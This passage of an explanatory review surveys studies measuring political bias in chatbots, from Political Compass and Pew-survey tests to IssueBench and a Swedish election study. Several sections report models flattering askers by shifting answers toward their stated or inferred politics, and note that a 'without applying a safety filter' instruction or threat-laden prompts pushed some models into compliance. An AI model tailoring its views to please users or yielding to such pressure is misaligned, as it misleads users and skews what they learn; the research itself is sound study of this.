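Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* in response. They pointed out that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rather than ChatGPT. Motoki and colleagues had justified this choice by saying that OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. But models in the same series can differ in post-training, and OpenAI had said it trained ChatGPT to avoid giving opinions on controversial political questions.

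Narayanan and Kapoor gave ChatGPT the same 62 statements and asked for its opinion. GPT-4 refused 52 times and answered directly five times. GPT-3.5, which most people were using because it was free, refused 33 times and answered directly 24 times. When the researchers made the models pick from a list of options, both answered directly about 80% of the time. In the study itself, the model never refused. Its instructions were to return a list in a fixed format with no explanation, which is far from how people normally use a chatbot.

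The fixed format caused another problem. The study's instructions put all the statements into one message and asked for the model's own answer, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's, side by side. When Colin Fraser, whose analysis Narayanan and Kapoor added to their essay, asked for the Republican's answer before the Democrat's, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican ones most of the time. Fraser also found strong signs that the model lost track of the task partway through the long list and began to give the same answers to every statement.

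This is the most damaging objection, since a political lean shouldn't reverse when two columns change places. Shuffling the statements could not prevent the problem, because the order of the three answers stayed the same in every run. Repeating the test 100 times could not prevent it either, since repetition reduces random variation but not systematic error. Motoki and colleagues reported that the result held with a second questionnaire, but they used the same layout there too.

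Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to its users but that this study provided little evidence of it. Rozado's 15 tests and the Brookings statements didn't involve asking the model how a partisan would answer, so Fraser's objection doesn't apply to them, but the objection about forced answers does.

### Comparing models with each other and with the public

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a Stanford University team led by Shibani Santurkar asked nine language models almost 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023).

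Santurkar's team compared whole distributions of answers, which is stricter than checking whether a model picks the most popular option. Suppose 55% of the public approves of a policy and 45% disapproves. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 99% matches the majority's answer but barely represents the people who disapprove. Similarly, the team found that newer models gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, while polls showed a divided public.

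Models trained only on internet text tended to resemble people with conservative views, lower incomes or less education, while those that companies had refined with human feedback tended to resemble liberal, richer and more educated people. None of the nine models matched the public closely, and the models represented some groups badly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people. Santurkar's team offered their comparison as a way to find gaps and warned developers against treating it as a score to maximise.

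*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) placed 14 models on the Political Compass and found even more variety. Google's BERT and its relatives, an older family of models that fill in missing words, scored as more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. Meta's LLaMA scored further to the right than OpenAI's recent chatbots.

This ranking is hard to interpret, partly because most of the 14 models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a program had to infer from their text whether they agreed with a statement. Feng and colleagues left out responses it could not classify with confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that this removed most of ChatGPT's refusals, which would make the model look more opinionated than it was. The ranking is still good evidence that language models do not automatically lean left.

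*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) later made the largest of these early comparisons, mostly of chat models, the kind people were using. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political tests each and repeated every test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests. The models came from many developers and included GPT-4, Claude, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

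Rozado avoided some of the problems in the study by Motoki and colleagues. He asked each question in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and randomly varied the wording around it. Ten of the 11 tests generally placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, where both scales run from −10 to 10, the average was −3.7 on economic questions (left-wing) and −4.2 on social ones (libertarian). The Nolan Test again placed most models in the centre. Rozado could not explain the discrepancy and said that more research was needed into whether such tests are valid.

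Refusals remained a weakness. On average, 11% of responses were unusable, rising to 33% for GPT-4, mostly because the model said it had no political preferences. Rozado's program repeated the question until it got a usable answer, up to ten tries in total. A model that declined a question 80% of the time would still have an 89% chance of answering at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the results would then show a position that most users asking the question would never see.

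Rozado accepted as fair the criticism that the tests forced models to choose from a list, and recommended that future studies examine longer, open-ended answers. He rejected the criticism that such results are mostly random. A model's scores typically varied by only about 8% from one attempt to the next, despite the changes in wording, and the results leaned the same way across different models and tests.

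### How well the findings fit together

The most consistent finding is that post-trained chatbots usually chose left-leaning answers when they had to choose an answer to a political question. Rozado found this with tests from several sources, and Santurkar's team found it with professional survey questions, using a sample of the public for comparison. This agreement is too broad to be explained by the flaws in any one study.

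There were two exceptions. Models without post-training, including most of those that Feng and colleagues tested, varied more in their political positions, and some resembled conservatives. Rozado also tested five such models and got scores near the centre, but their answers were often incoherent and hardly differed from random choices. The other exception was the Nolan Test, which gave different results from nearly every other quiz in both of Rozado's studies. This is a reason to be careful about any result that depends on a single questionnaire.

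By early 2024 nobody knew whether the left lean in test results also appeared in ordinary use. People seldom ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a slogan, and developers had not published enough about real conversations for outsiders to design realistic tests. It was also unclear how long any result would stay true, as the Trump poem had shown. Most of the quizzes used a political centre chosen by their designers, so a left-leaning score did not show how far a chatbot's answers were from the views of actual voters.

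## How do questionnaire tests work, and what do they measure?

A questionnaire test gives a language model political questions with a fixed set of answers and turns its choices into a score. The main versions compare those choices with different reference points. The Political Compass uses a centre that its designers chose, OpinionQA uses the answers of real groups of Americans, voting advice questionnaires use the answers of political parties, and a benchmark from 2026 uses votes in parliament. In all of them, the score depends partly on how the researchers word the questions, which language they use and what they tell the model about the person asking.

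### The Political Compass

The Political Compass has 62 statements. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but they can't choose a neutral answer. Fourteen statements are in the section on the economy, and the others cover the respondent's country, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. The website converts the answers into an economic score, where negative numbers are left-wing, and a social score, where negative numbers are libertarian.

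The website does not publish its formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working out the weights from the resulting scores. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither. Because fewer statements affect the economic score, each one counts for more. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social answer.

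The statements are also politically unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, sorted them by hand and found that agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 and the left-wing answer to 20. The other six, such as one about astrology, have no clear political side. A model that tends to agree with any statement will therefore score further to the right. This can't explain chatbots' left-wing scores and, if anything, makes them look too moderate.

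A score near the centre is hard to interpret because random answers also average out near zero. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scored near the centre when Debevc and colleagues tested it. After correcting for the imbalance in the statements, they found that 50% of its answers pointed in a left-wing or libertarian direction, which is what guessing would produce. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the figure was about 70%. The small model's answers had no detectable connection to the politics of the statements, so its score did not reflect moderate views.

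### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares models with real people instead of with a centre chosen by a test's designers. It uses OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew surveys. The researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, rather than having it write an answer. They set aside any option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%. The result is a spread of opinion, like that of a group of respondents, which they can compare with the spread among Democrats, Republicans or other groups.

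The comparison has to take account of the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all", although neither gives the group's answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one spread into the other. For N ordered options it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1:

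distance = (gap after option 1 + gap after option 2 + … + gap after option N − 1) / (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from A (strongly support) to D (strongly oppose), and the answers are as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Cumulative share after A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.60, 0.90, 1.00 |
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 |
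| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.25, which divided by three gives a distance of about 0.08. The gaps between the model and the Republicans are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 1.50 and give a distance of 0.50, so the model is much closer to the Democrats on this question. Santurkar and colleagues subtracted each distance from 1 to get a similarity score, here about 0.92 for the Democrats and 0.50 for the Republicans, and averaged the scores over all the questions.

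The real differences were far smaller than in this example, partly because supporters of both parties answer many Pew questions similarly. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which Motoki and colleagues also tested, had a similarity of 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. The political leaning of the model's answers also varied by subject, and its answers on religion were conservative.

A high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has captured a group's views. An older OpenAI model called ada, which had no post-training, scored 0.798 with liberals and 0.810 with conservatives, higher than text-davinci-003 on both. A model can get scores like these by spreading probability evenly across the options. In the example above, a model that gave every option 25% would be 0.17 from the Republicans and 0.25 from the Democrats, so it would look mildly Republican without favouring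 any answer.

### Voting advice questionnaires

Before elections in many European countries, websites ask voters whether they agree with a few dozen policy statements and then show them which parties gave the most similar answers. The parties supply their own answers, so researchers who use these questionnaires don't have to decide which answers are left-wing.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) compiled ProbVAA, a dataset of 239 statements from seven countries, including Germany, Poland and Spain. For each statement they added three paraphrases, one version with "not" inserted and one with the opposite meaning. A model that supports a statement should also support the paraphrases and reject the two reversed versions. The researchers also used six instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels and collected 30 answers to every prompt. They counted a statement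 towards a model's political position only if the model clearly favoured one side and passed all these checks.

Negation caused the most inconsistency. Six students answered a sample of the statements for comparison. Llama 2 70B, the largest open model tested, was as consistent as the students when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same. When "not" reversed a statement's meaning, the students scored −0.69 and the model −0.36, where −1 would be perfect consistency. So some of the answers that a simpler test would count as political opinions were reactions to the wording.

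On the statements that remained, the models agreed with left-wing parties more often than right-wing ones, and this was clearest in the larger models. The larger models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but they also supported tougher law-and-order policies and had no consistent position on migration. A single left–right score would not have shown these differences between issues.

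Left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more of the statements than right-wing parties did, so a program that always answered "agree" would look left-wing. To check for this, Ceron and colleagues examined the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and the models were still closest to the left in both. The same habit would make a model look right-wing on the Political Compass, so it is worth checking any result against a questionnaire with a different balance.

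### Votes in parliament

Someone has to choose the statements in a voting advice questionnaire. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, tried to avoid that choice by using motions that parliaments had voted on: 2,701 in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain. They removed the introductions, which often argue for the motion, and kept only the part that proposes an action. Each model then had to vote "for" or "against" each motion, though it could also abstain on the Spanish ones.

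The simplest result is the percentage of motions on which a model voted the same way as each party. Chen and colleagues also placed the models on two scales that political scientists use for European parties. One runs from economic left to right, and the other from green and libertarian values to traditional and authoritarian ones. Experts had already scored most of the parties on both. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a party's expert scores from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. They tested the method by leaving out one party at a time, and its predictions accounted for at least 81% of the variation in the expert scores.

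In all three countries the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with parties of the right and far right. The models appeared more moderate on the two-scale map. In the Netherlands their economic positions were close to those of the centre-left, but they were much less progressive on social issues, scoring around 5 to 6 on the social scale, while the Dutch progressive parties scored around 1 to 2.

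Real votes have problems too. A party may reject a motion it likes because of a deal with its coalition partners, while a model has no such deals to consider. The regression also used data from only 9 to 15 parties per country. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were small or old by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the chatbots most people now use.

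Another of their experiments comes closer to a test of even-handedness. They told the model which party had proposed a motion, changed the party's name and left the text alone. For each party they calculated:

party effect = % of motions supported with the party's name − % supported with no name

If a model supports 60% of motions without a party name and 50% when the name of Vox, a Spanish far-right party, is attached, the effect is −10 points. Most models supported motions less often when a right-wing party's name was attached, and the drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Effects for left-wing parties were weaker and less consistent. Because the proposals were identical, these differences are good evidence of unequal treatment. But a party's name also helps indicate what a vaguely worded motion is likely to mean in practice, so some of the effect may reflect reasonable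 inference.

### Forced and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten of those studies used instructions meant to make the model pick one of the four options. To test the effect of such instructions, the researchers gave ten models the statements and options without telling them to choose.

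Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never picked an option. The fourth GPT model picked one for only one of the 62 statements. A version of Mistral 7B picked options most often, but still failed to choose about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95 the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were outright refusals. A questionnaire with four options cannot record a two-sided answer, although many users would find that kind of answer the most useful.

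Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful instructions, from a request to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the researchers added threats. A published score may therefore cover only the models and statements on which a particular form of pressure worked.

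Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on economic questions and −1.9 on social ones. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten such phrasings. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The shift in its overall score was larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website in 2020, though this implies that the website put the two men only about three points apart on 20-point scales.

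The researchers also asked two models to express a clear opinion in free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in their own writing. No statement changed in the other direction. About two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were towards the right, and most of those on social questions were towards the libertarian side. Some of the social shift may come from the questionnaire's design. For most of its social statements, agreement counts as authoritarian, so a general tendency to disagree would look libertarian.

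Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make claims only about the setting they tested. This is right for claims about how far a model leans, but the direction of the lean was more stable, as both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten multiple-choice phrasings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test on similar grounds, citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires.

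### Three hundred versions of the same test

Debevc and colleagues measured this instability. They varied eight features of the test at once, including the language, the instruction, the order of the options and whether the answers had letters or numbers. Testing every combination would have been impractical, so they took a sample of 300 that covered every feature evenly. They gave all 62 statements to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under each of the 300 combinations, in 14 languages.

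Averaged over all these conditions, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. Language was one of the strongest influences, often moving a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is enough to change a ranking of similar models but too little to move a clearly left-leaning model to the right. Slovenian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German, so the effect didn't depend simply on how widely a language is used. Debevc and colleagues therefore saw the differences as measurement drift. They found no sign that a model adopts a country's political outlook when it uses that country's language.

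One instruction told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out their answers in English, this instruction raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement with the claim that astrology is accurate by 1.2 steps. These similar increases on unrelated claims look more like general compliance than a change of political position.

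Letting a model reason before it answered could also change its score. When the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning first, their economic scores were 0.33 points further left than in ordinary chat, and their scores varied less between versions of the test. More consistent scores are not necessarily more accurate, because all the scores can shift together.

All these effects are small compared with the effect of asking a model to play a role. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on economic questions by default, −7.4 when told to answer as a Marxist and +6.9 when told to answer as a supporter of free markets. A model may also change its political answers without being told to, if it adjusts them to suit the person who seems to be asking.

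### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Survey researchers have long known that people give different answers to different interviewers. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do something similar. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

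When the prompt contained no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel used the same distance measure as OpinionQA and found that the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the survey questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 questions that divide the parties most.

The researchers then asked the same 500 questions with the same answer options, but added one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

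| What the asker says | Questions on which the models are closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican…" | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left all six models closer to Republicans on most of the questions. Five of the six crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass, while GPT-4o moved towards the centre but stayed on the left. The progressive sentence raised the share by 10 to 17 points. Measured by average distance, the models moved about eight times as far towards a conservative asker's party as towards a progressive asker's. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher studying AI made almost no difference.

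Törnberg and Schimmel suspected the models already assumed a particular kind of asker. They had the models describe the person most likely to be asking, and 94% of the 353 usable descriptions named a researcher, pollster, academic or someone similar. Most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In another test, on 30 very partisan questions, the models had to pick the option the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, they picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

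These results suggest that a standard test partly measures sycophancy. A model may recognise a survey, infer that a researcher wrote it and give the answer a researcher might like. That would also explain why answers changed so little when the user claimed to be a researcher.

### Sycophancy or a real lean?

A model could also have a real left lean and adapt equally to everyone, but look lopsided because of a ceiling effect. For example, a model might be closer to Democrats on 75% of questions by default, 90% with a progressive asker and 30% with a conservative one, all within the ranges above. Its 45-point fall is three times the size of its 15-point rise. But it could rise by only 25 points and could fall by 75, so it moved 60% of the available distance in both cases.

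The distance measure has a similar limit. In the main experiment, each model gave one answer per question, and one answer can't match a group whose members disagree. In the earlier four-option example, a model that picks A is 0.25 from the Democrats, and no other single option would bring it closer. A model that already picks the most typical Democratic option can't move closer to Democrats, even if it adapts strongly to the asker. This could explain much of the eightfold difference.

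Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling is part of the explanation. They argue that adaptation must still matter because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. But that correlation is based on only six models, and some of it is arithmetic. If all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that started further left must have moved further.

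The models' guesses about the asker are not conclusive either. When asked to rate the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they gave an average of 3.9, close to the midpoint. Such a moderate rating does not obviously fit with their guess that the asker wanted the Democratic answer three times out of four. The models may have named the answer they would have given anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves warn that a model's account of its reasons may not match the process that produced its answers.

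The best evidence of a real lean comes from a smaller check in the same study. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing homework for a civics class, or a retiree who had received the survey in the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, these introductions changed the models' average distance from Democrats by less than 0.04. The sentence introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47. If the models leaned left only to please researchers, the lean should have shrunk much more when a retiree was asking. But the answers to the retiree and the ordinary American moved slightly right, so assumptions about researchers may explain a small part of the default result.

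Törnberg and Schimmel also accept that the default lean is real, in that all six models answer more like Democrats when given no information about the asker. They did not show that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone can write a prompt that implies nothing about the asker. They recommend that researchers publish a model's results for several kinds of asker, since one score can't describe how the model answers all of them.

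Researchers also dispute whether "sycophancy" is the right word. A model may treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models on 418 German voting advice statements and found that the models adjusted their answers when told to play political characters. The researchers called this steerability, meaning that the model does what the user asks, and rejected the term sycophancy. But a role-playing instruction is different from a user's statement about themselves, a distinction also discussed in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). Törnberg and Schimmel had some askers say only that they worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the progressive Center for American Progress. The same lopsided pattern appeared, though more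 weakly. These askers did not tell the model to play a part, so at least some of the change looks like adaptation to the asker.

Other research has found that chatbots also adapt to users' politics outside questionnaires. According to Fortune (2025), an MIT study during the 2024 election found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed chatbots' answers to varying degrees. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to pose as users with different political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, who are not typical of the public.

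### Personalisation in real accounts

The Princeton audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts tested adaptation under more ordinary conditions. The participants didn't announce their politics to the chatbot, which could draw only on what it had stored from their earlier conversations. The questions were ones voters might ask, such as how tariffs had affected the country or where the Senate candidates in Ohio stood on corporate corruption.

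ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Each participant's account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The researchers then calculated:

memory effect = average difference between answers with different settings − average difference between answers with the same setting

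If answers with different memory settings differ by 0.9 points in slant and answers with the same setting differ by 0.8 points, memory accounts for 0.1 points. The Algorithms+Elections Project found roughly this on its seven-point scale. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations and was largest for questions about the news.

Answers moved towards the user's own party on average, but this shift could make an answer more balanced. When a Republican in Ohio said that prescription drug costs mattered most to them and asked whom to vote for, the answer leaned towards the Democrats (−1.5) with memory off and was neutral with memory on.

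This shift is tiny compared with the reversals that Törnberg and Schimmel produced, but the two experiments measured different things. Stating the user's party immediately before a multiple-choice question is a much stronger cue than scattered facts from old conversations, many of which may have had nothing to do with politics. The Princeton figures are also preliminary. They may be slightly too low because a chatbot can often see the user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the answers used as the neutral comparison may have been somewhat personalised.

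## How one-sided are the answers to ordinary requests?

People usually ask a chatbot to write or explain something, and its answer can set out both sides of a dispute even if the model would pick the left-wing option on a questionnaire. Most tests with more ordinary requests still found that answers favoured the left, at least by American standards. But answers that leave out the other side altogether are much rarer when the request is neutral and the model has room to reply.

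### Requests for a piece of writing

The largest of these tests is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They removed non-English messages and those on irrelevant subjects such as programming, then used GPT-4 to find about 32,100 messages about politics. A program grouped similar messages, and from these groups the researchers drew up a list of 212 issues, ranging from marijuana legalisation to the Yugoslav Wars.

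The requests also came from real users. About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each message with a blank and removed any words that took a side, but they kept the spelling mistakes, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". The researchers combined each of the 3,916 different templates with each of the 212 issues in three framings. The neutral framing only names the issue, such as "capitalism", while the other two add that it is good or bad. This gives 2,490,576 requests. For their own experiments they used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 requests.

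A model grader, Llama 3.1 70B, then scored each text on a five-point scale. A text scores 1 if it gives only arguments in favour and 5 if it gives only arguments against. It scores 2 or 4 if it overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other, and 3 if it is neutral or roughly balanced. Refusals have their own category. When Röttger and colleagues compared the grader with human readers, it almost never scored support as opposition. Most of its errors were between texts that give only one side and texts that briefly mention the other, so the results are more reliable about which side a text favours than about whether it leaves the other side out.

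The researchers tested ten models, released between 2024 and mid-2025, and looked for issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into the same category. With neutral requests, every model had such a majority on at least 156 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, was the most consistent:

| Framing of the request | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | Balanced | Mostly against | Only against | Refusal | No majority |
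|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| "…being good" | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| "…being bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

In the first row, GPT-4o mini gave only one side on 36 issues. Hardly anyone would want a balanced essay on many of these, such as domestic violence and the Holocaust. The 12 issues on which it wrote only favourable texts are more revealing because, along with helping the homeless, they included reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language, which divide Americans. The model was usually balanced on the ethics of abortion. Texts that favoured one side and briefly mentioned the other were about twice as common as completely one-sided ones.

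The other two rows show that GPT-4o mini usually argued for the side it was given, although it often added an unrequested point for the other side. Across the ten models, issues that drew more one-sided praise by default tended to draw less one-sided criticism when the user wanted criticism (a correlation of −0.58). A user who disagrees with a model's default position may therefore get a weaker text than one who agrees with it.

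The models had very similar defaults, and the two issues on which they differed most both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed in China, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions there, while the other models were critical. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a poor way to check whether the first one slanted an essay.

### Comparing the texts with American voters

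A favourable text about carbon cuts is not left-wing in itself, so Röttger and colleagues needed a reference point. They took voters' answers to 20 matching questions from iSideWith, a political quiz website, and calculated the same score for voters and models:

score = share in favour − share against

If 10% of a model's texts favour the death penalty, 60% oppose it and 30% are balanced, the model scores −0.5. The models' actual scores on the death penalty were between −0.51 and −0.47. Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04.

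On average across the 20 issues, the models were 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. They were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. On eight, they were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in a progressive direction.

The difference between 0.27 and 0.77 is too large to dismiss, but the comparison covers only the issues that appear in both sources, and iSideWith's users are volunteers. The scores also mean slightly different things for models and people. A model that writes only balanced essays scores zero, but voters on the site could answer only yes or no, so a party scores zero when its supporters are evenly split.

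### How neutral is a neutral request?

The words used to name an issue can favor one side. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, measured how much this matters by comparing two ways of writing test requests. One used templates like those in IssueBench. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole requests after seeing examples from real users. Both sets covered six subjects, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and contained requests for information, opinions and writing. Three people ranked the generated requests about as lifelike as real ones and the templated requests as less lifelike.

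Chalkidis gave GPT-5.4 mini both the template requests and the generated ones, and had three other models score its answers from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. Answers to neutral requests averaged 0.48 points from neutral when the requests came from templates, but only 0.07 when they were generated. The model and the subjects were the same, so most of the apparent lean came from how Chalkidis built the requests.

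The problem is clearest on climate change. One phrase had to fit into every template, so Chalkidis used "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Answers to requests for information containing this phrase leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action, compared with 0.39 for the generated requests. The phrase presupposes that a policy response is needed, so the model was partly answering a leading question. Likewise, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" led to answers that favoured Ukraine. These two subjects accounted for 85% of the total difference between the methods.

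IssueBench uses different phrases, so Chalkidis's gap cannot simply be subtracted from its results, but some of its phrases have a similar weakness. "The reduction of carbon emissions" names something to be done, so an essay on it will tend to explain why and how to do it, while "the ethics of abortion" invites a debate. This difference in wording may explain part of the contrast between GPT-4o mini's one-sided texts on emissions and its balanced ones on abortion.

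The generated requests may err in the opposite direction. Chalkidis wanted the neutral ones to sound even-handed, and an even-handed question encourages a balanced answer. Many real users word their requests less carefully, so 0.07 is probably too low for ordinary use, just as 0.48 is probably too high.

Requests that assumed a view exposed a lean that had not shown up with neutral requests. When the generated requests for information assumed a favourable view of immigration, GPT-5.4 mini's answers moved 0.78 points in that direction, but they stayed almost exactly neutral when the requests assumed that immigration should be restricted. The answers on climate change followed the same pattern. On Ukraine, the answers leaned 1.15 points towards Ukraine if the user seemed to support it, and still very slightly towards Ukraine if the user seemed to support Russia. The model followed users in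 both directions only on the adoption of AI.

This is a failure of even-handedness, and it reverses the pattern in the multiple-choice experiment described earlier, where models moved much further for a conservative asker than for a progressive one. Those models had little room to move further left, while GPT-5.4 mini's answers to the generated requests started near zero. The cues also differed, since the users in the generated requests hinted at a view on one subject and did not name their party.

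### The same kind of test in Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench for the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. It combined translations of 77 IssueBench templates with 107 policy proposals, most of them from voting advice websites that also list the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. With three framings and six models, this produced 148,302 texts.

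The models responded very differently to neutral requests. The OpenAI model behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's texts gave only supporting arguments on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal.

The wording of the requests offers a simpler explanation for that last result than political convictions do, because the proposals came from both left and right. As one example of the neutral framing, Bruinsma and colleagues give a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that supplies only arguments for the euro has done what the user wanted.

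The scores for individual proposals also suggest that the models argued for whatever proposal the request contained. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that a consistent progressive would oppose. They averaged +0.63 on imprisoning children. A positive score here is therefore weak evidence that a model favours the proposal.

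Differences between the models are more reliable, because all six received the same requests. Grok was more conservative than the others on both gender proposals, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal. The largest gap was on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. Grok's answers were also more favourable to banning burqas in public and to deporting people for minor offences.

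To compare a model with a party, the researchers averaged the gaps between their positions on the 97 proposals for which they had party positions:

distance = average of | model's position − party's position |

The Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52, though Grok was practically as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. No difference between parties was statistically significant for any model. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

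The claim in that press release's title, that the models belong in the middle, is less certain. Parties could take positions of −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A model whose texts were all balanced would therefore be at least one point from every party, and would look closest to the party that gave the fewest strong answers, whatever that party believed. A model that argued strongly for half the proposals and against the other half could also average out near the centre. Bruinsma and colleagues also had not finished checking their model grader against human readers.

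They suggest that the models look more moderate in Sweden than in America because Swedish politics is further to the left, for example on taxes and welfare. This is plausible, since a text in favour of public health insurance would place a model with the Democrats in America but with nearly everyone in Sweden. Testing the idea properly would require using the same proposals in both countries.

### What readers notice

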